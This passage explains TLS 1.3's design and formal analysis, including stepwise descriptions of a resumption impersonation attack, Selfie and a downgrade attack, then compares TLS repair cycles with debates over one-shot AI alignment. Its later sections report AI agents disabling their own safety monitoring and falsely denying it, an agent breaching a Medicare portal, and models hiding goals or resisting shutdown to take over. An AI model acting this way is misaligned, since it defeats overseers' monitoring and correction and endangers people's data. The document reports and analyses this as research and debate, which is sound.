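| CBC suites | BEAST, Lucky Thirteen, POODLE | AEAD only |
| RC4 | Keystream biases | AEAD only |
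| Renegotiation | The 2009 attack, Triple Handshake | Separate messages for new keys and for client certificates |
| Primes chosen by the server | Logjam, Triple Handshake | A fixed list of approved values |
| Server signature over a few values | Logjam | Signature over the handshake so far |
| MD5 signatures | SLOTH | Stronger hash functions |

### Proofs by hand

TLS 1.3 stopped encrypting the Finished messages with the application data keys, which made it much easier to analyse than TLS 1.2. Dowling and colleagues proved that the record layer could safely use the keys from the draft 5 handshake.

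Draft 7 took much of its handshake from OPTLS, a protocol that Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed to be simple and had analysed in detail. But OPTLS assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie-Hellman value, and hardly any certificates did. The working group let the server sign such a value with its ordinary key instead.

That meant an attacker who could use the server's signing key just once could sign their own Diffie-Hellman value and impersonate the server for a long time. The group therefore made the signature also cover data from the client's current session. Servers now had to compute a new signature for every handshake, but a stolen signature was much less useful to an attacker.

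The designers accepted one weakness for speed. A returning browser can send a request with its first message, before the server has contributed anything new to the connection. An attacker can record this early data and send it again, so a shop that accepted orders this way might process one twice. The standard does not claim to prevent such replays. The working group added warnings after Bhargavan and colleagues described how an attacker could replay an authenticated user's data.

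### An attack on a planned feature

Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe analysed draft 10 with Tamarin, a program that can find attacks on a model of a protocol or prove that there are none. The researchers write each step of the protocol as a rule, such as how a server in a given state responds to a given message. The attacker in the model can intercept, alter and replay every message but cannot break the encryption. The researchers then state the properties they want to prove, for example:

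If a party accepts a session key from an authenticated partner, and the attacker has not already obtained either side's long-term key, the attacker never learns the session key.

Tamarin assumes that the property fails and searches backwards for a sequence of steps that could have led to the failure. If every path ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

The 1998 search of SSL 3.0 covered two clients and one server, whereas Tamarin sets no limit on the number of sessions. Without a limit, the search can be endless, because a resumed session may come from another resumed session, and so on. The team first had to prove that every such chain begins with a full handshake. The whole analysis took about six person-months.

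Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to show that the core of draft 10 was sound. The working group was also considering letting servers request a client certificate later in a connection, including a resumed one. The client would sign a hash of the handshake messages, except the Finished messages. When Cremers and colleagues added this proposal to their model, they could no longer prove that a server knew which client it was talking to. They examined the part of the proof search that had failed and found an attack.

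In TLS 1.3, resumption depends on a pre-shared key, a secret that both sides keep from an earlier session, and an identifier that tells the server which key to use. The attack lets a malicious website impersonate a visitor at a bank:

1. The victim connects to the attacker's site, and the attacker connects to the bank. Each connection produces its own pre-shared key. The attacker gives the victim the same identifier that the bank gave the attacker.
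2. The victim resumes the session with the attacker's site. The attacker resumes the session with the bank and copies each side's random value to the other. The Finished messages differ because the keys differ, so the attacker computes the right one for each connection.
3. The attacker requests a page that needs a client certificate. The bank asks for one, and the attacker passes the request to the victim.
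4. The victim signs the hash. The messages it covers are the same on both connections, so the signature is also valid at the bank. The attacker forwards it, and the bank accepts the attacker as the victim.

This resembles Triple Handshake but would have been more damaging, because the attacker knows the keys throughout and can read everything the bank sends.

Members of the working group told the researchers they had not known such an attack was possible. Draft 11, the first to include the new feature, made the client's signature cover the server's Finished message as well. That message depends on the pre-shared key, so the bank would reject a signature made for the attacker's site. No website needed an update, because none had deployed the feature.

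In February 2016 the Internet Society hosted a workshop called TRON ("TLS Ready or Not?"), where researchers, engineers and members of the working group compared results like these. Analysis continued until shortly before release:

| Draft | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hand proofs | The record layer can safely use the handshake's keys |
| 10 | Tamarin | Core sound, attack on planned client authentication |
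| 10 | Hand proof by another team | Secure, but without the planned feature |
| 11 | ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin | Initial handshake secure |
| 18 | ProVerif and CryptoVerif, which models the cryptography in more detail | Goals met, but early data open to replay |
| 19 | Record-layer code with a proof | Worked with Chrome and Firefox |
| 21 | Tamarin | Many kinds of handshake met their goals, with unexpected behaviour in later client authentication |

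### Imitating TLS 1.2

The proofs did not cover how old equipment would react to the new messages. Böck (2018), in *Does TLS have to change constantly to make it future-proof?*, describes the compromises made for such equipment. Some servers still failed when a browser offered a newer version, so the designers left the old version field at the number for TLS 1.2 and listed the versions the browser supported in an extension, which old servers ignore.

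Middleboxes, such as firewalls that inspect traffic, also broke connections whose messages did not look like TLS 1.2, so the designers made the TLS 1.3 handshake resemble a resumed TLS 1.2 session. They brought back the change-cipher-spec message, though the receiver now ignores it. Böck calls the result needlessly complex but deployable.

To keep the problem from returning, David Benjamin of Google invented GREASE. A browser that uses it adds made-up version numbers and cipher suites to its opening message, and a correct server ignores them. A server that cannot handle unknown values fails immediately, while its makers can still fix it, rather than years later when a real new version appears. Benjamin also proposed temporary variants of TLS 1.3 that would change every few weeks. Böck thought this might be necessary because manufacturers were unlikely to learn from their mistakes.

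### Flaws found since 2018

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published Selfie, an attack on connections that use a pre-shared key, installed on both machines in advance, instead of certificates. If each machine can act as either client or server, an attacker can send a machine's opening message back to it. The machine answers with the right key, so it accepts the connection as one to its partner. It might then save a backup to its own disk while recording that the partner has a copy. Earlier proofs did not cover this case because they relied on the assumption that each key belonged to one client and one server. Giving each machine a fixed role for each key prevents the attack.

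The year before, a team led by Eyal Ronen had found that a man in the middle could bypass TLS 1.3 by forcing a connection to use an older version. The attack required a server that still accepted RSA key exchange in the older version, and the attacker had to be able to run a program on the server's hardware and observe the processor's cache. The attacker then used a form of Bleichenbacher's attack to recover the premaster secret before the browser gave up. TLS 1.3 servers put a warning pattern in their random value when they agree to an older version, but they sign this value only in a Diffie-Hellman handshake, so an attacker can remove the pattern from an RSA handshake.

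Neither attack broke the certificate-based TLS 1.3 handshake that browsers use. That is encouraging, but TLS 1.3 is only eight years old, and many attacks on earlier versions came more than ten years after the first warning. It is also hard to tell how much the analysis contributed, because removing CBC mode, RC4 and RSA key exchange would have stopped many of the attacks of 2011 to 2016 without any proofs. The clearest benefit of the analysis was finding the attack on the proposed client authentication, which closely resembled an earlier attack on deployed software.

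### Repair or replace TLS 1.2

Peter Gutmann, who wrote the encrypt-then-MAC extension, preferred to repair TLS 1.2. From 2016 he circulated a proposal, TLS-LTS, for devices that may go years, or even a decade, between updates. It combined encrypt-then-MAC and the extended master secret with a server signature over both hello messages, which would have stopped Logjam. A manufacturer could add these changes to existing code instead of implementing a largely new protocol. However, both ends of a connection would have needed the update, as with TLS 1.3, and TLS-LTS would not have had the body of proofs that TLS 1.3 had.

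The IETF has since stopped developing TLS 1.2 and will approve only urgent security fixes and two kinds of minor registration. Salz and Aviram set out this policy in the standard *TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze*, which the RFC Editor announced as RFC 9851 on 15 July 2026.

The freeze rules out post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Salz and Aviram (2024) wrote in an early draft that post-quantum cryptography for TLS 1.2 "WILL NOT be supported". A device that cannot move to TLS 1.3 therefore has no standard way to use post-quantum cryptography.

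A companion document, RFC 9852, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), requires new protocols to use TLS 1.3 by default but lets them allow TLS 1.2 as an extra option. Salz and Aviram concede that administrators can configure TLS 1.2 securely, but consider this much harder than with TLS 1.3.

### Changing a protocol that has proofs

People kept proposing changes to TLS 1.3 that the existing proofs did not cover. In early 2024 one proposal stalled because nobody had formally analysed it, and the working group had no policy on when a change needed analysis. Deirdre Connolly, one of the group's chairs, suggested a panel of volunteer experts to judge whether each change needed it and estimate the work involved. Connolly pointed out in *Proposal* (2024) that a small change might require a new security model, while a large one might fit an existing proof. The group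 set up the panel, known as FATT.

Post-quantum key exchange is a much bigger change. In ML-KEM, which the US has standardised, one side sends a public key and the other uses it to send back a secret. A hybrid key exchange derives the connection keys from both an ML-KEM secret and an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman secret, while a standalone exchange uses only ML-KEM. Connolly (2026), who wrote the draft for the standalone exchange, argues for offering it because some regulations require it, it can reduce key sizes or computation, and it is simpler.

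*Faster Post-Quantum TLS 1.3 Based on ML-KEM* (2024) stated that a handwritten proof of the TLS 1.3 handshake would still hold if a suitable key encapsulation mechanism replaced Diffie-Hellman. But the computer-checked proofs relied on Diffie-Hellman giving both sides the same result whichever exponent is applied first, a property that ML-KEM lacks. In *FATT Chance* (2026), Kobeissi supplied a new proof using ProVerif.

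Kobeissi found no attack that exploited the different roles of the two sides, and the IETF draft *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange* (2026) accepts that this asymmetry is not a problem. The hybrid stays secure unless an attacker breaks both of its parts in the same session. With standalone ML-KEM, an attacker who breaks that algorithm can read the connection and may also be able to forge the server's Finished message.

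Preuß Mattsson replied that many TLS libraries limit how long a handshake can take, so an attacker could not forge the message in time unless ML-KEM were completely broken. The Logjam attack got around such limits, which is a reason for caution. But one of its methods relied on reused keys, and Preuß Mattsson notes that the working group has now banned key reuse.

The dispute was also about how the working group made decisions. In January 2026, Bernstein complained to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, about the group's adoption of the standalone draft (*Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*). In June, Andrew Lee alleged in *Re: FATT Chance* that the chairs had declared a consensus that did not exist, and that only outside pressure had led the group to recommend the hybrid over the standalone version. Salz answered that the standalone version was never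 going to be recommended. Connolly confirmed in *Re: FATT Chance* that every draft had marked it as not recommended, which answers Lee's point about the recommendation but not the complaint about consensus.

The IESG approved the hybrid as a proposed standard. In its *Last Call* (2026), the IESG asked for final comments by 13 August on publishing the standalone version as an informational document. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that the standalone draft had already been through three final reviews in the working group.

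### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A proof of the TLS 1.3 handshake cannot rule out a flaw in the algorithms it uses. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

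The companies named no algorithms and did not mention TLS. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the call and moved their own migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

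## What the patch cycle implies for one-shot alignment

Engineers repaired SSL and TLS while banks, shops and mail providers were using them. Some AI researchers argue that nobody will be able to repair very capable AI this way. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and one-shot alignment is the claim that the first system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe must already be safe, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

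### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for this claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system. His argument has five main premises:

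1. Several groups will eventually be able to build an AI that could kill everyone. If the leading group holds back, others will catch up within a few years.
2. If such a system is misaligned, it will kill everyone, so nobody can learn from the failure.
3. Developers therefore have to train and test on weaker systems, and the alignment they achieve has to carry over to a much more capable one.
4. Some problems appear only at the dangerous level, and others return after a patch has suppressed them in weaker systems.
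5. A capable system has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off.

If all five hold, the first dangerous system has to be safe from the moment somebody runs it.

Yudkowsky would accept a system that could stop others from building a dangerous AI and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, without requiring certainty or perfect values. He also thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, either a time limit or a single critical try alone would threaten humanity.

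Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expanded the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their prediction that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, defines aligning an ASI as getting useful work from it reliably and without a catastrophe.

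The chapter compares this task with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can test a probe on the ground but cannot reach it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares take the lesson from computer security that attackers look for the rare cases a program's designers never considered.

### The argument from computer security

Yudkowsky had already explained that lesson in two fictional dialogues in 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of being one of them, so random testing would never find any. But somebody who understands the program may be able to construct one. The expert adds that the searching matters more than the hostility, because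 anything that searches hard for a particular outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to search in this way.

The dialogue contrasts two ways of defending a system. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them one at a time. If thieves might read the password file, this programmer encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with a "security mindset" tries not to assume that nobody can read the file, and so has the system store only one-way hashes, which let it check a password but do not reveal it.

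The responses to Lucky Thirteen show the same contrast, though Yudkowsky does not use TLS as an example. Langley's long OpenSSL patch hid the result of the padding check, while the encrypt-then-MAC extension removed the need to hide it.

Yudkowsky applies the same rule to AI. He would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than have the developer assume that it improves too slowly to become dangerous overnight. Its safety would then not depend on guessing the speed correctly, although another mistake could still defeat the design.

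The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that few fields resemble computer security and that intuitions from it are a poor guide to alignment. Attackers share their methods, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. Training an AI to have good values usually involves no such opponent. Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's use of human evolution as a warning about training, because evolution shaped human minds indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the AI directly.

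Pope's objection is strong if training goes roughly as intended, since a mostly well-aligned system has no reason to look for gaps in its own safeguards, but it is weaker if training produces a system with goals of its own. The history of TLS is little help in deciding which is more likely, because its attackers were always people outside the protocol.

### Why people could survive TLS failures

Four circumstances limited the damage from the TLS attacks. None of the TLS researchers was writing about AI, so whether these circumstances would also hold for a misaligned AI must be inferred.

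Researchers were the first to publish the main attacks, from BEAST to SLOTH, and they often warned vendors in advance. Nobody can be sure that they were the first to use them, because a thief who replays a stolen cookie looks like the customer to the server. Adrian and colleagues suspect that the NSA was reading VPN traffic long before they published Logjam. Researchers can also attack a weak AI system before anyone else does. If a system could overpower people, they would have to provoke the dangerous behaviour earlier, in a weaker model. Yudkowsky accepts that this can help, but only with problems that somebody has predicted.

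The harm from each attack was also limited. CRIME stole one user's cookie at a time, and the general form of DROWN cost $440 per decrypted session. In a comment on Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a former fraud-prevention consultant defends companies that tolerate weak security. Banks lose some money to fraud every year and can refund their customers, so the elaborate precautions experts want may cost more than they save. Yudkowsky largely agrees about ordinary products. His fictional expert says it is reasonable to fix bugs as they appear if the software doesn't destroy anything important when it fails.

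Bruce Schneier, who examined SSL 3.0 with Wagner in 1996, made a similar distinction in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (Schneier on Security, 2022). He wrote that attack technologies develop faster than defensive ones, and that failing to act in advance becomes fatal once a successful attack could threaten the whole species. He was writing about technology in general and gave biotechnology as one example.

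Vendors could still ship updates after every TLS attack, even if site operators installed them slowly. An AI company that runs a model only on its own computers can act faster, because it can withdraw the model from every user at once. It cannot do so if people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or if the model has copied itself elsewhere.

Finally, TLS had no goals to protect, so it did not resist correction, although site owners and software makers often did because repairs cut off some of their customers. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. This failure does not prove that trained systems will resist correction, but it does mean that developers cannot yet rely on a general theory of how to prevent such resistance.

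By definition, two of these circumstances no longer hold once a system can take over the world, because the harm would not be limited and nobody could release a fix. The open questions are whether weaker systems would reveal the problem first and whether training can produce a system that accepts correction.

### Harm that no patch can undo

TLS can also fail irreversibly. As with the 1024-bit primes, an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once breaking the key exchange becomes feasible. A repair therefore has to be in place before the traffic is recorded, possibly decades before anyone can decrypt it.

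Software makers and site operators have handled the quantum threat better than most older ones. Many popular sites have already adopted post-quantum key exchange, although nobody is known to have a quantum computer that could break the older kind. By contrast, most sites kept accepting the RC4 cipher for years after researchers had published attacks on it. The quantum case suggests that people can act on a warning before a working exploit exists, at least when a few large providers can make the change for everyone.

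That was easier than alignment is likely to be, for two reasons. Cryptographers had known since 1994 which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, so they knew what to replace. They also had candidate replacements that outsiders could attack for years before anyone deployed them. Alignment researchers do not agree on what will fail, and they cannot yet test their methods on a superintelligent system.

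Recorded traffic also shows that harm can be irreversible without creating a one-shot problem. If an attacker decrypts a recording, the victims cannot make those messages secret again, but they survive and can protect later ones. Yudkowsky's claim depends on the stronger premise that a failure leaves people unable to respond.

### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential reply in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding a model's inner workings that present methods do not meet. He thought the lack of a second try would make the problem much harder for institutions,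 because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI, but would make much less difference to the science.

Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin* that this kind of learning is possible, and writes that people can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems. The dispute is over how much of that information will still apply later. The dispute goes back at least to March 2016, when Yudkowsky (2016) told Christiano he was nervous about whether their disagreement could be tested before the "mission-critical stage".

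The history of TLS partly supports both views. Researchers learned from Triple Handshake how resumption could undermine client authentication, and two years later Cremers and colleagues found a similar attack on a planned feature of TLS 1.3, before anyone had deployed it. Christiano has this sort of learning in mind. The padding attacks are closer to Yudkowsky's fourth premise. OpenSSL's 2001 and 2003 repairs stopped the known attacks but failed against later ones that used better measurements, and its 2013 repair led to a new bug.

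In *Security Mindset*, a software security practitioner who writes as elspood describes cross-site scripting, in which attackers get a website to run their code in other people's browsers. The industry needed many failures before people understood what a correct fix looked like, and elspood doubts that alignment researchers will get several real examples of each kind of failure. In the discussion of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood adds that alignment is in many ways a different problem and might be solved before software security is.

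With TLS, unlike cross-site scripting, the correct repair was often known before the attack. Encrypting before computing the MAC, for example, was a known repair before Lucky Thirteen. People usually lacked a strong enough reason to change working software, and a demonstrated attack often gave them one. If alignment goes the same way, researchers may find good methods without a catastrophe, and the harder task will be persuading developers to use them. This fits Christiano's division between the scientific and the institutional problem.

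### Will there be one gap or many small steps?

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, challenged the idea of a single critical moment. He argued that AI has so far improved continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times, and that developers will give each generation of models longer tasks and more independence than the last. If alignment methods are failing, he expects accidents to grow in size well before one could kill everyone. Society will also have stronger AI to defend itself with as the models improve. Barak thinks people might still ignore the accidents, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

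According to the first reply under Barak's post, gradual progress does not remove the gap. However small the steps are, people at some point pass from failures they can observe to a failure that kills them, and methods developed before that point still have to work after it.

Whether the earlier failures would be visible depends partly on whether a misaligned model would hide its goals. In another commenter's example, models can reliably hide their goals above capability level X and could take over above a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study deceptive models only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Models that get caught may also differ in important ways from those that don't.

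Barak finds this unlikely. A model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. It would also have to care about almost nothing except a takeover, yet be content to leave the takeover to a later model. He does accept that if AI models throughout the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, the result could be extinction.

TLS flaws could also stay hidden for years. Some servers, for example, still accepted SSL 2.0 when it seemed to be switched off. But a deceptive model would try to avoid detection, which a TLS flaw can't do, so the time it took to find these flaws is weak evidence of how long such a model could go undetected.

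Barak also calls the book's position "anti empirical", because its authors could dismiss any success with present models as belonging to the time before the gap. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They work on automating jobs with AI, and they say their critics expect this work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question. Their complaint is still fair to the extent that no test on a weak system could settle the matter. However, a commenter on Barak's post named results that would change their expectations, such as models that almost never fail safety tests, delete a user's code or lie in their written reasoning, or a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a very small language model from 2019, works.

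### Defences outside the model

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much should depend on alignment. They consider AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They want alignment to be only one of many defences against AI risks, and they call resilience the most neglected. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate species. If they are right, the second premise fails, because one misaligned system would meet obstacles it could not quickly overcome.

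The history of TLS gives this view some support, because other defences often limited what an attacker could do with a broken connection. For example, CSRF tokens blocked some uses of the renegotiation flaw. But slow organisations delay defences as well as attacks. More than four years after TLS 1.2 was published, most popular sites still did not support it, so they could not use its AEAD suites.

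Several defences are also less useful if one method defeats them all. Suppose each of seven defences fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all seven fail together once in ten million attempts. If the same trick gets past every one, they fail together 10% of the time, and the last six add nothing. Yudkowsky illustrates this in his dialogue with seven keys hidden on one computer, where an attacker who can read the disk directly may find them all. Kapoor and colleagues' proposal holds up better against this objection if the defences are really different, such as a check on who can order dangerous biological material and a plan for running a hospital without computers. Whether they would hold against a superintelligent opponent depends on how powerful it could become, which the two sides disagree about.

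### Incidents and reviews in 2026

AI developers already repair systems after release. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or using websites. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

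Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These incidents fit Barak's prediction that failures will appear while they are still small, and that developers can study them. They also show that correction is already harder than it was with TLS, because an AI model, unlike a TLS server, can switch off its owner's monitoring and then deny it.

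METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

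That is reassuring about the models METR reviewed, but the main reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. TLS was similarly weak when its safety depended on what attackers could not yet do. The small timing difference that Dierks and Rescorla left in TLS 1.1 seemed harmless until the Lucky Thirteen attack exploited it, and by then it was in servers across the web.

### Calendar time or rounds of repair?

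Finding and repairing a flaw in TLS often took only months. OpenSSL released a defence against predictable IVs three months after Dai described the attack in February 2002. Cremers and colleagues needed about six person-months to analyse a TLS 1.3 draft, and the next draft included the correction. Getting from SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.3 still took more than twenty years, and rapid progress in AI would be a serious problem if alignment needed that long. But much of the time not spent finding and repairing flaws was spent waiting for a working exploit or for others to replace old software.

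This suggests that TLS needed repeated rounds of attack and repair more than it needed decades. Before a release, these rounds can follow each other quickly because changes won't break any customer's software. *AI safety mindset* similarly uses cryptography as a model, recommending that AI researchers expect others to try to break their proposals, since anyone can invent a scheme that they cannot break themselves.

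The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that AI can already speed up the search for flaws. Replacing the affected algorithms will be slower, since even these two companies, which control their own software, expect to need months.

Faster rounds would help alignment only if researchers could tell whether a repair had worked. The BEAST team knew its attack had worked when it recovered the cookie. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has no equally reliable test, because a system that behaves well might be aligned or deceiving its developers.

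Researchers also disagree about whether to trust AI with alignment research. Barak says Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI will be either too weak to help much with alignment or too capable to trust. He rejects that division and wants AI to play a growing role in safety research. But in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* he, too, doubts that developers can build an AI scientist, have it solve alignment and only then deploy AGI, because he expects no clear gap in time between those stages.

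Competition could use up any time AI saves. Yudkowsky's second dialogue estimates that making a new kind of system secure adds at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less. Its security expert warns that people can always turn a fast, careful method into a faster, careless one. The TLS working group could spend four years on TLS 1.3 because TLS 1.2 with AEAD suites protected connections in the meantime. An AI company could likewise keep selling its existing models while it tested the next one, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor that tested less.
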